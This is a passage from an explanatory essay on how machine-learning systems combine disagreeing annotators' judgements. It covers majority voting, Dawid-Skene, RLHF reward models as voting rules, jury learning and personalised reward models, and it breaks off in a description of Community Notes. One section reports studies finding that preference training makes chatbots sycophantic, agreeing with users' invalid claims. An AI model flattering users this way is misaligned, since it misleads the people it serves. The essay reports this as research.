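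The staff and residents could have gone on disagreeing indefinitely, but the shelter would have had to make some decisions in the meantime. If it had to report its number of successes to a funder each year, the staff would presumably have filled in the form. Their definition of success would then have become the official one, and a reader of the report would not have known that the residents had a different one.

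## Combining annotators into one label or one reward

The shelter's funder wanted one number a year, and a company training an AI model often wants something similar. Suppose it is building a filter that hides insulting comments. It pays annotators, people who label examples or compare a model's outputs, to judge thousands of comments, then adjusts the filter until its answers match their labels. When annotators disagree, the company needs a method of aggregation, a rule that turns many judgements into one label, score or ranking.

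The trained filter is analogous to an I-we account, but only analogous, because it measures each person's judgement against a collective one. Engineers can combine labels to train a model without believing that the combined label is what makes a remark an insult. Still, the rule they choose for combining labels affects which remarks the filter hides, regardless of their views on norms.

### Majority labels

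The simplest rule is to take the majority's answer. If three of five annotators call a remark an insult, its label is "insult", and the filter learns the same thing from it as if all five had agreed. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) also describes a soft version that keeps the proportions, here 60% insult and 40% not. The soft label records that annotators disagreed, but not who disagreed or why.

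*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, each labeled by three annotators as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Its results suggest that training on majority labels makes a model overconfident about posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, where confidence is least justified. These results don't establish the claim in the title. They cover only one boundary in one dataset, and they don't show that the dissenting labels expressed values, since a lone dissenter may simply have misread the post.

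### Estimating who is reliable

Majority voting also gives careless annotators the same weight as careful ones. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a method for cases in medicine where several people may record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the true one. Their method is still a standard baseline for new ones.

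The method assumes that every item has a true label, which nobody sees, and that every annotator has her own rates of error. Suppose for the moment that we know these rates. The three annotators who called the remark an insult are right 60% of the time, the two who disagreed are right 90% of the time, and before anyone voted the remark was as likely to be an insult as not. If the annotators make their mistakes independently, then

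P(these votes, if it is an insult) = 0.6³ × 0.1² = 0.00216;

P(these votes, if it is not) = 0.4³ × 0.9² = 0.05184.

The probability that the remark is an insult is therefore 0.00216/(0.00216 + 0.05184), or 4%. The majority is almost certainly wrong.

With some true labels, one could find each annotator's error rates by counting mistakes. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) describes Dawid and Skene's method as an approximation to this when no true labels are available. *CrowdAgent* (2025) sets out the method's two alternating steps. The first uses the current estimates of the error rates to calculate how probable each label is for each item. The second treats those probabilities as if they were correct and re-estimates how often each annotator errs. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

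The information comes from the annotators' agreement on other items. Suppose that half of a long series of remarks are insults. Two annotators who are each right 90% of the time will agree on about 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the remarks. Two who are each right 60% of the time will agree on only about 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, hardly more than the 50% expected by chance. One annotator of each kind will agree on about 58%. So the two dissenters stand out because they agree with each other so often.

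However, the same rates of agreement would appear if the two dissenters were right 10% of the time and the other three 40%. The calculation above would then give a 96% probability that the remark was an insult. The labels can't rule this out, so people who use the method have to assume that most annotators do better than chance. That assumption is reasonable for many tasks, but they can't learn it from the agreement. The method therefore doesn't remove Brandom's difficulty about identifying experts.

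It also can't distinguish unreliable annotators from annotators with a different standard. Suppose three of the five annotators always agree with one another, the other two always agree with each other, and the two groups give the same answer for 70% of remarks because they understand "insult" differently. The method assumes that each remark has a single true label. It fits the data best by treating the three as always right and the two as right 70% of the time, because three people repeatedly making the same mistakes would be a bigger coincidence than two people doing so. If the smaller group had two more members, the method would rate the other group as unreliable instead.

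The method can work well when the correct answer doesn't depend on the annotators' opinions. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on sorting shop products into categories, using votes that matched the known true label at a rate set by each annotator's accuracy. With three, five or seven votes per product, the method recovered the true label more often than majority voting did, by six to seven percentage points. The advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points when no annotators were adversarial, and rose to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed products that belonged in a category more often than they wrongly included others.

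*AGORA* (2026), a paper on combining AI judges' ratings, shows that Dawid and Skene's model is the wrong one when quality is a matter of degree rather than category. The model may then do no better than a simple average of the ratings, however many items there are. Applying it to insults first raises the question of whether each remark has a true label at all, since the model assumes that it does.

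### One score for each answer

Labels aren't enough to train a chatbot, because a question can have many acceptable answers. Developers therefore often show annotators two answers and ask which is better. They use the choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

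The usual reward model assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. The formula does not mention who the annotator is. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that treats RLHF as a kind of voting, explain that this makes annotators interchangeable and treats their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. Dawid and Skene's method at least keeps a record for each annotator.

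Suppose the conflicts are not noise, and 55% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C while the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Annotators compare each pair of answers equally often and always choose the one they rank higher.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0.99 |
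| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 1.52 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | 0 |

Annotators prefer A to each of its rivals by 55% to 45%, and most think it is the best answer. But the scores that best fit these comparisons rank B first and imply that annotators would prefer A to B only 37% of the time.

The scores come out this way because training has to fit all the comparisons at once. Halpern and colleagues prove that, at the best fit, each answer's predicted win rates have the same average as its actual ones. Here the model predicts that A will beat B 37% of the time and C 73% of the time. Both figures are wrong, but their average, 55%, matches the actual average. Since raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rates, the answer with the highest average win rate must also get the highest score.

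Ranking candidates by their average win rate amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard reward learning follows this rule whenever the choices depend on something missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. Versions of the underlying mathematics are much older, but engineers had mostly thought they were estimating a quantity, and the result showed that they were also using a voting rule to combine annotators' preferences.

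The rule can override a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank colours red, green, blue and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins seven of the individual pairwise comparisons and blue wins six, so the rule puts red first even though three of the five people like blue best.

This result isn't obviously bad, since everyone ranks red first or second, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues observe that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, with the familiar drawback that it can favour bland ones. But someone who asked what the group thinks is best could defend either colour, and nothing about the five people determines which voting rule to use. List and Pettit's judges faced the same problem in choosing between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion.

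### Details that change the winner

In the first example, leaving C out would have put A ahead of B by 55% to 45%. Every annotator thinks C is worse than B, so it is odd that C determines whether A or B ranks higher. C affects the result because B gets credit for beating it unanimously.

Near-copies can have the same effect. If the comparisons included nine slightly different versions of A, and annotators were evenly split between any two of them, each version would have an average win rate of 0.51, compared with 0.505 for B, and A would again rank first. Chatbots routinely produce near-copies because they can word the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues report a correction that gives less weight to answers that have many similar ones, but somebody then has to decide which answers count as similar.

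The ranking also depends on the order of the steps. Many developers first replace the annotators' choices on each pair with the majority's choice, then train the reward model on the result. With the same annotators, A then wins both of its comparisons, B wins one and C wins none, so A ranks first.

Annotators who understood this could exploit it. If the 55% who prefer A pretended to think that C was better than B, the average win rates would be 0.55 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.45 for B. A would then win because of a claim that nobody believes. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out more generally that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. An annotator who does this is voting for the result she wants instead of judging which answer is better.

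A reward model can even rank two answers in the opposite order from every annotator. The proof about win rates allows each answer to have any score, but a real reward model has to score new answers, so it relies on features that many answers share. As a crude example, if a model used only length and annotators usually preferred longer answers, it would score a long answer above a short one even if every annotator had preferred the short one. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem that such reversals can occur in a wide class of reward models that combine fixed features linearly. Even Wright's 1980 account, on which there is no standard beyond the community's own agreement, would not allow a unanimous judgment to be reversed. A reward model is therefore an imperfect analogue of a communal verdict, since it may enforce a ranking that no member of the group accepts.

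### What comparisons leave out

A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not how much she cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to college in the United States. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families. Suppose reading about the grants makes each of these users worse off by 1 unit and each of the others, who make up 20% of users, better off by 50 units. Including the information would benefit users by 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 units on average. But 80% of the comparisons favor the answer without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

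Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much this can cost. They define a method's distortion as the best average benefit that any model could give its users, divided by the average benefit that the method's model gives them, in the worst case. Standard RLHF, in their words, fits the preferences of a "mythical" user who best explains everyone's choices. Their bounds depend on a number β, which measures how closely each person's choices follow her own preferences. If each user makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

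(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

When β is 5, someone who gets the full benefit from one answer and none from the other picks the right one more than 99% of the time. The formula then gives about 2.5, so no method can guarantee users more than about 40% of the best possible average. Larger values of β lower this limit, because people who always choose the answer they prefer, even slightly, reveal nothing about how strongly they prefer it.

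For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice this minimum. It can grow exponentially with β when training must also keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour, which is usually the case. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. Instead of using scores, it looks for a way of answering that no other would beat, on average, in direct comparisons. In the example with three answers, it would always choose A. Sometimes majority preferences form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, even though each annotator is consistent. No set of scores can represent a cycle, but Nash learning can accommodate one by giving different answers at different times.

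Haghtalab has since helped to soften the conclusion about RLHF. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse a version that limits how extreme the scores can be. They find that it does nearly as well as possible on average if the answers that annotators compare are typical of what the chatbot produced before RLHF. Otherwise it does moderately worse, unless the mismatch is extreme, when the loss can be larger. So disagreement among users doesn't usually make RLHF fail by this measure.

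The measure is an average, however, so it can be good even when one group does badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, note that the guarantee for Nash learning applies to the whole population and not to the groups within it. If half the users benefit only from one answer and the other half only from another, any fixed policy gives an average benefit of one half, even a policy that always gives the same answer and so never benefits half the users.

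Combining annotators' judgements can do as much damage when they were given conflicting instructions as when they disagree with each other. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a public dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harm judgements preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness judgements and 25.1% for one trained on both. When they instead trained a model to give each answer a range of possible scores, and judged answers by the bottom of the range, the figure fell to 13.4%. This model was safer because it kept some information about the disagreement, although it didn't record which instruction each annotator had followed.

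### How much annotators disagree

Agreement among annotators varies a good deal with the task. *TaP* (2025) reports that people comparing pairs of chatbot answers agreed nearly 80% of the time. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), 677 people rated how private various texts were, with about 55 ratings per text. Their overall agreement score was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement.

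Annotators also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had originally thought it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had thought it slightly better. The sample is small, but the results suggest that not every label reflects a settled standard. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that developers should ask whether an annotator had a stable preference before they ask how to combine it with other people's.

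Inconsistency can't explain differences between whole groups. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) compared 28 models by having 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two chatbots at once and pick the better one. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. A single overall ranking would not show these differences. Magistral Medium, for example, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55, and in Britain it came second among the young and tenth among the old.

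By contrast, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements of what to do in various situations, with ten annotators per situation. It found that demographic groups were about equally likely to choose actions showing a given trait. This is some evidence that not every disagreement follows demographic lines. But two groups can favour caution equally often overall and still favour it in different situations.

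Where groups do differ, the combined result is likely to reflect the larger group's view. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented the views of some social groups, and adds that pooling can hide answers that people would have found acceptable. An annotator who picks A over B may think that both are fine, but the reward model learns only that A is better.

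### Human comparisons and written principles in 2026

Leading developers still use human comparisons, but they also train models on written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses a principle to choose between two answers, replacing the annotator's choice. *The Specification Trap* (2025) names RLHF and constitutional AI as the two methods that companies use at scale. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law article, says that all the leading laboratories use RLHF, though its evidence for OpenAI and Google comes partly from their announcements about earlier systems, such as Google's Bard.

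The companies disclose little about the balance between human choices and written principles in training. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic writes that paid workers help to improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also writes that the later stages of training aim at the values in its constitution, a public document about how its models should behave. Anthropic repeated both statements in a September document on its next models. Neither document gives the share of training that depends on human choices, so readers cannot tell which kind of guidance has more influence.

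Developers also mix human and AI judgements in a single dataset. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models built from such data. The team separated uncontroversial preferences from those that might be disputed, and asked whether one reward model can capture the whole range.

A model can apply written principles without taking a vote, but Halpern and colleagues point out that choosing the principles is itself a way of combining preferences, as is deciding what to do when two principles conflict. People who share a principle can also disagree about whether a particular remark violates it, just as people who share a definition of an insult can disagree about whether a remark is one. When a model applies a principle against demeaning people, its judgment will match one side of such a disagreement, based on an understanding of "demean" learned from human writing and human labels.

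AI annotators agree with one another more than people do, over 90% of the time in the tests that *TaP* reports. But models that learned from much the same text may also make the same mistakes.

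## Modelling each annotator or user separately

A company building a comment filter can train a model to predict what each annotator would say about a new comment and decide later how to combine the predictions, instead of turning five people's answers into one label before training. Predicting each annotator separately looks more like Brandom's scorekeeping, because it keeps a record for each person and produces a group verdict only when somebody asks for one.

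### Two questions to put to annotators

The uses of such records depend on what the annotators were asked to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of instructing annotators. In *descriptive* annotation, annotators give their own views, which suits a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful. In *prescriptive* annotation, they all apply a written guideline whether or not they agree with it, which suits a company enforcing a content policy.

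To illustrate the difference, they had 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, in three groups of 20:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement corrected for chance (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply these detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply this short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition produced no more agreement than asking people how they felt, as one would expect if people can share a definition and still apply it differently. The detailed guidelines got people to apply nearly the same standard, but their agreement doesn't show that the standard was good.

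When annotators are applying a guideline, disagreement means that someone has misapplied it or that it is unclear. Disagreement may be either a mistake or a real difference in standards when they are giving their own views.

### A separate output for each annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that majority labels can be inconsistent even when every annotator is consistent. Usually only a small panel of people labels each post. If most of one panel finds a phrase offensive and most of another does not, two posts containing that phrase get opposite labels, and a model trained on them has to fit a difference that came from who was on each panel.

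Their alternative is a network with two parts. A shared part turns each post into a list of 768 numbers, and a small separate layer for each annotator turns those numbers into the probability that she would call the post hateful. Each annotator's labels are used to train both her layer and the shared part, so predictions about her also benefit from posts that only other people labelled.

They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, about three to a post. The majority vote of the 18 predictions matched the real majority labels slightly better than an ordinary model trained on those labels did, with an F1 score of 59.5 against 57.3. (F1 combines the share of hateful posts a model finds with the share of posts it flags that are hateful, and 100 is perfect.) Training a separate model for each annotator did worse, at 53.5, because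 each model learned from only one person's labels. Disagreement among the 18 predictions also tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did.

The results were weaker on a second dataset, in which 82 people had labelled emotions in Reddit posts. The network beat the ordinary model on only two of six emotions. Some annotators had labelled fewer than a hundred posts, and some had never marked a given emotion as present, so their layers had little or nothing to learn from. With only the 53 most active annotators, the network did better on four of the six emotions, by small margins, but leaving out the other 29 conflicts with the aim of preserving every annotator's perspective.

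### Jury learning

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) worked with far more annotators and far fewer labels from each. In their dataset, 17,280 people rated the toxicity of 107,620 social media comments from 0 to 4, with five ratings per comment. Most people had rated only 20 comments, too few to train a layer for each person, so they borrowed a design from recommender systems. These systems predict how much a customer will like a film from her own ratings and those of other customers.

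The model predicts one person's rating of one comment by combining three kinds of information. A language model trained on tweets turns the comment into a list of numbers. The annotator has her own list, which training adjusts to fit her ratings. Each group she belongs to, based on traits such as gender, race or politics, also has a list, which training adjusts to fit the ratings of all its members.

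The model joins these lists and passes them through two kinds of layers. *Cross layers* multiply entries from different lists, so they can represent, for instance, that one annotator is strict about jokes on religion but lenient about swearing. Ordinary layers capture less regular combinations. The model outputs a single predicted rating, and training reduces the squared difference between it and the actual rating.

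Someone running a forum then chooses the composition of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws twelve annotators who fit, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many other such juries and reports the median of the averages, which limits the effect of a few badly predicted jurors.

The choice of jury can decide the result. Suppose a comment counts as toxic if the average rating is above 1, and the model predicts a rating of 1.5 from every woman and 0.5 from every man. With six of each, the average is exactly 1, and the comment stays up. With seven women and five men it is

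(7 × 1.5 + 5 × 0.5)/12 = 1.08,

and the filter hides the comment. The system can search for the smallest change of this kind that would reverse a decision, so a user can see how much depends on one seat.

On new comments, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary model that did not account for who was rating. A version given people's groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modelling individuals. The ordinary model's average error was especially high for Black annotators, at 1.12, and the full model reduced it to 0.65. When moderators of online communities chose juries, they included 2.9 times the original share of non-white people, and the filter's decision changed for 14% of comments.

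A jury of this kind is still a "we", but one that somebody has openly chosen. Gordon and colleagues regard the choice as a normative decision for whoever builds the filter. Choosing the jury openly seems to me better than leaving it to whoever signed up to annotate, though it doesn't explain why the jury's average should make a comment toxic. The predicted jurors also don't deliberate, so the result is closer to an opinion poll than to a jury's verdict.

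### Predicting the spread of answers

Some systems predict only a soft label for each item, meaning the share of annotators who chose each label. This shows how opinion divides but not which annotators chose which label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that compared this approach with predicting each annotator's choice. Teams could do either or both, and 15 teams submitted predictions on four datasets, covering sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another.

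In one example, four people rated how sarcastic the reply "hi" was on a scale from 1 to 6. Two answered 1, one answered 2 and one answered 3. The competition scored a predicted spread of answers by how much of it would have to move, and how far, to match the real one. If a system predicted that everyone would answer 1, a quarter of the predicted answers would have to move one step and another quarter two steps, so the distance would be 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.75. The winning system's average distance on this dataset was 0.746, about the same as in this example.

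Individual annotators' labels were hardest to predict where there were many annotators. On the irony dataset, with 506 annotators in nine languages, the winning system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong. Always guessing the most common label got 31.6% wrong, and no other team did significantly better than this baseline. On the sentence dataset, where four people labelled everything and explained their choices, the best system got 12.4% wrong, compared with 34.5% for the baseline.

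The three leading systems all predicted each annotator's labels first, then added up the predictions to get the spread of labels. Examples of an annotator's past labels helped the winning system a great deal, but demographic details made almost no difference. Another team's model did improve when given annotators' nationality and ethnicity. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well any of these systems would predict the labels of someone new.

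### Too few labels from each person

Most people label very little, so models have to infer the rest of their views. *Beyond Consensus*, a 2026 survey of models of annotator disagreement, explains that representing each annotator with a list of numbers, as jury learning does, can work for thousands of people with few labels each. Choosing the items well helps. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites earlier research in which a few labels on highly controversial texts were enough to beat a general model. That makes sense, because when an annotator agrees with everyone else that a death threat is hateful, her label doesn't show how she differs from them.

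One can also model groups of annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators whose past labels agree, and its group models outperformed both majority labels and one model per annotator. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) groups annotators by demographics instead. It combines representations of the annotator's group and the group a text is about, so it can predict, for example, how older women will judge remarks about immigrants.

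Demographic pooling makes good use of scarce data but risks stereotyping. Suppose 70% of the older women in a dataset call a certain kind of remark an insult. A model given only an annotator's age and sex will predict "insult" for all of them and be wrong about the other 30%. As scorekeeping, this is worse than inaccurate, because if Sam held Ruth to a claim on the grounds that most women her age accept it, he would be attributing to her a commitment she had never undertaken.

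Jury learning partly avoids this by representing individuals as well as groups. But the fewer labels someone has given, the more a prediction about them relies on data from other people. Gordon and colleagues warn that such a system may erase unusual perspectives and leave its users falsely confident that those perspectives have been taken into account. Grouping people by their past answers at least uses what they said, though people may give the same answers for different reasons.

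### Reward models for individual users

Chatbot developers can make a reward model personal in much the same way. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, give user u's score for answer y to prompt x as

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w + d_u).

Here e(x, y) is a list of numbers representing the prompt and answer, and V contains a few directions along which answers can differ. The weights w are common to all users, and d_u is user u's departure from them. If one user likes bluntness and another hates it, their departures can have opposite signs. Setting every d_u to zero reduces the formula to a single reward model, so one can measure how much the personal part contributes.

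The personal part of the model contributed almost nothing to predictions on two datasets of real people's preferences. On one of them, removing it changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Fitting it to a new user from five comparisons made predictions about her 1.2 points worse than using the common weights. The method could find personal tastes when they were strong. On invented users with conflicting preferences, it was right 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a single set of weights. Eldagla and colleagues add that real users may still have personal preferences that are weaker or that the model represents badly.

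They also found a bug in the published code for an earlier method. The code stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore pick the preferred answer by its punctuation, and was right about 98% of the time. Fixing the bug reduced this to about 59%.

Tests on real people have had similar results. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had given their preferences two years earlier. Each talked with four chatbots without knowing which was which. Participants preferred the two trained on the earlier preferences to a generic chatbot and to one that had only a written description of the participant. But training on a person's own preferences was only marginally better than training on everyone's. When an AI model played the part of each participant, it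 reproduced the overall ranking of the chatbots but predicted individual preferences poorly.

That last result is awkward for the field because researchers often test personalised reward models on artificial users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, relies on three common benchmarks whose users are all constructed or simulated. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead built pairs of answers in which only one answer met a particular user's requirements. The best general model, which did not see the user's profile, chose correctly up to 76% of the time. Models fine-tuned for personalisation mostly scored between 57% and 68%, though they were at a disadvantage because the benchmark has only one question per user. If a model can do this well without knowing who is asking, many "personal" requirements must be shared by other people.

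### A rater who is wrong about the speaker

Suppose these models worked perfectly, and predicted every label that every annotator would give. Would they then be keeping score?

Suppose a 74-year-old man writes "well done, you old crocks" on the forum of a running club for people over seventy, to which he has belonged for years. Maya, a rater, mistakes him for an outsider and labels the remark an insult. By her standard, members may tease one another about their age, but the same words from an outsider are insulting.

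A label predictor stores "insult" next to Maya's name. This correctly records her attitude, and she will probably say the same tomorrow if nobody corrects her. Sam, who runs the club, can keep two records on her, as Brandom's scorekeepers do. Maya's standard is that such a remark is an insult if and only if the man is an outsider. She believes he is one, so she concludes that the remark is an insult. Sam knows he isn't, so he records both that Maya calls the remark an insult and that, by her own standard, it isn't one.

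Leo also labels the remark an insult, because he thinks jokes about age demean old people whoever makes them. If he and Maya both learn that the man is a member, only Maya has a reason to withdraw her label. If three people on a panel of five called the remark an insult, and Maya and Leo were two of them, correcting Maya's mistake reverses the majority without anyone changing their mind about what an insult is.

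I think a good predictor may often come close to people's standards if it has better input. If the input includes who belongs to the club, and Maya usually knows this too, the model can learn that she calls such jokes insults only when they come from outsiders. It will then predict "not an insult" here, as her standard requires. But this prediction would be an error in training, because Maya's actual label was "insult". To get a perfect score, the model would have to reproduce her mistakes as well. If she regularly misjudged who was a member, it would learn that pattern as readily as her standard.

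Whether Maya's label is a mistake depends on what she was asked. If she was asked whether she personally found the remark insulting, she answered truthfully, and the man's membership is irrelevant. If she was applying a guideline that allowed such jokes between members, her label was wrong, and a supervisor could correct it.

Annotators' reasons make it easier to tell such cases apart. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues had four annotators judge whether one sentence followed from another and explain each label they chose. At least a month later, the same four judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still upheld their own explanation for it.

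One text said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. An annotator inferred that they could cost as much as $5 and explained, "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", apparently having misread cents as dollars. In the second round, all four annotators rejected this explanation, including the one who wrote it. Another annotator had thought the text contradicted the $5 figure. Two of the other three accepted that explanation, but it still counted as an error because its own author later rejected it. Overall, annotators upheld 89% of their own explanations.

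This procedure comes closer to scorekeeping than any of the label predictors do. It separates mistakes from differences in standards, and a majority can't overrule an annotator about what her own label should have been. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same second round to distinguish texts that are hard for everyone from lasting differences between annotators. But a later judgement is still only another attitude, and it can repeat the original mistake. If nobody tells Maya that the man is a member, she will read her explanation a month later and uphold it.

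*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators also record which guideline they applied to each item, because ordinary labels don't show it. If Maya had recorded "outsider", a supervisor would know what to check, but somebody would still have to look at the membership list. A system that did this would need its own view of who was a member, and that view could be wrong, as Sam's could.

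### Agreeing with the user

Information about what a user believes is useful, but a chatbot can misuse it. If Maya asks whether the remark was insulting, the chatbot might flatter her by agreeing with her, when a helpful answer would tell her that the man is a member.

Kirk and colleagues found that training on people's preferences made chatbots more sycophantic, and that people rewarded this in short conversations. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured a narrower fault they call inappropriate agreement, in which a model simply goes along with a claim that deserves some challenge or qualification. They wrote 3,298 user messages containing such claims. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Adding a conversation with a different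 user also raised it, so adaptation to the current user doesn't fully explain the increase.

They found less support for the common explanation that human annotators reward flattery. In three preference datasets, the preferred answers were only slightly more agreeable on average, but the datasets differed greatly. When users made invalid moral claims, voters on a public chatbot website favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while annotators for a project on diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

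To measure any of this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had to record whether each claim was valid and whether the user believed it. A personalised reward model does not represent validity. It estimates which answer Maya will prefer, and that may well be the one that says she was right.

### When people share an outcome

A forum can meet different users' wishes separately, for example by hiding a comment from Maya and showing it to Leo. But when people share an outcome, such as which of two patients gets a clinic appointment, someone has to turn their separate wishes into one decision. Giving each person her own AI agent doesn't guarantee that the decision will be good.

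Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated four settings in which people compete for something limited. Researchers share a computing budget, programmers share a queue for adding code before a deadline, patients share a clinic's calendar, and groups share a food order or a booking. In each setting, they compared a team of agents, each serving one user and able to message the others, with a single agent serving everyone. The results for Claude Opus 5 in the first three settings were:

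| Setting and measure | One agent per user | One agent for all |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Code queue: value of code added in time, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic: urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

For group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did. In about 95% of team runs, somebody sent that request to the agent placing the order. But that agent often ordered before the message arrived, so it had the request when ordering in only about half to two-thirds of runs. In the computing setting, many agents did nothing. With another model, Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

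These failures could be reduced while keeping a separate agent for each user. When the researchers told the clinic's agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on what they heard from other callers, Opus 5 teams succeeded 95.3% of the time, better than the single agent. In the food and booking setting, Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which teams had failed. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 45.5% of reruns with no change, and in 73.1% when the system blocked orders until the agent had read its messages. Adobe Research's *TeamFusion* (2026) also gives each member of a team a separate agent, but the agents inform a joint decision that people make. In a study with professional designers, participants rated over three-quarters of their agents' comments as representative of their own reasoning.

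In the computing setting, "worse" means worse by a score that Paliskara and colleagues devised, which valued each job by the priority its user had conveyed. This is reasonable for an experiment, but researchers who disagreed about whose job mattered most would have to settle that before they could say which arrangement had served them better.

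## Letting disagreeing people assess one another

Researchers who disagree about whose job matters most could also talk to one another. If one explains that she will lose her grant unless her results are ready by Friday, another may let her go first. Neither averaging their priorities nor predicting each person's separately would have led to this, because he changed his mind in response to her reason.

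Some systems let many people respond to one another's judgements, at least in a limited way. How closely they resemble Brandom's scorekeeping depends on who may challenge a judgement, whether reasons can change the outcome, and whether people can later find out that a consensus was wrong.

### Support from people who usually disagree

Through Community Notes, volunteers called contributors add corrections or context to other people's posts on X, formerly Twitter. They also rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) explain that X at first used a majority rule, counting a note as helpful if at least 84% of its raters said it was. But contributors tended to favour notes by people who shared their politics. In February 2022 X switched to a "bridging" algorithm,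 which looks for support from raters who usually disagree with one another.

The algorithm counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It predicts the rating that rater u will give note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

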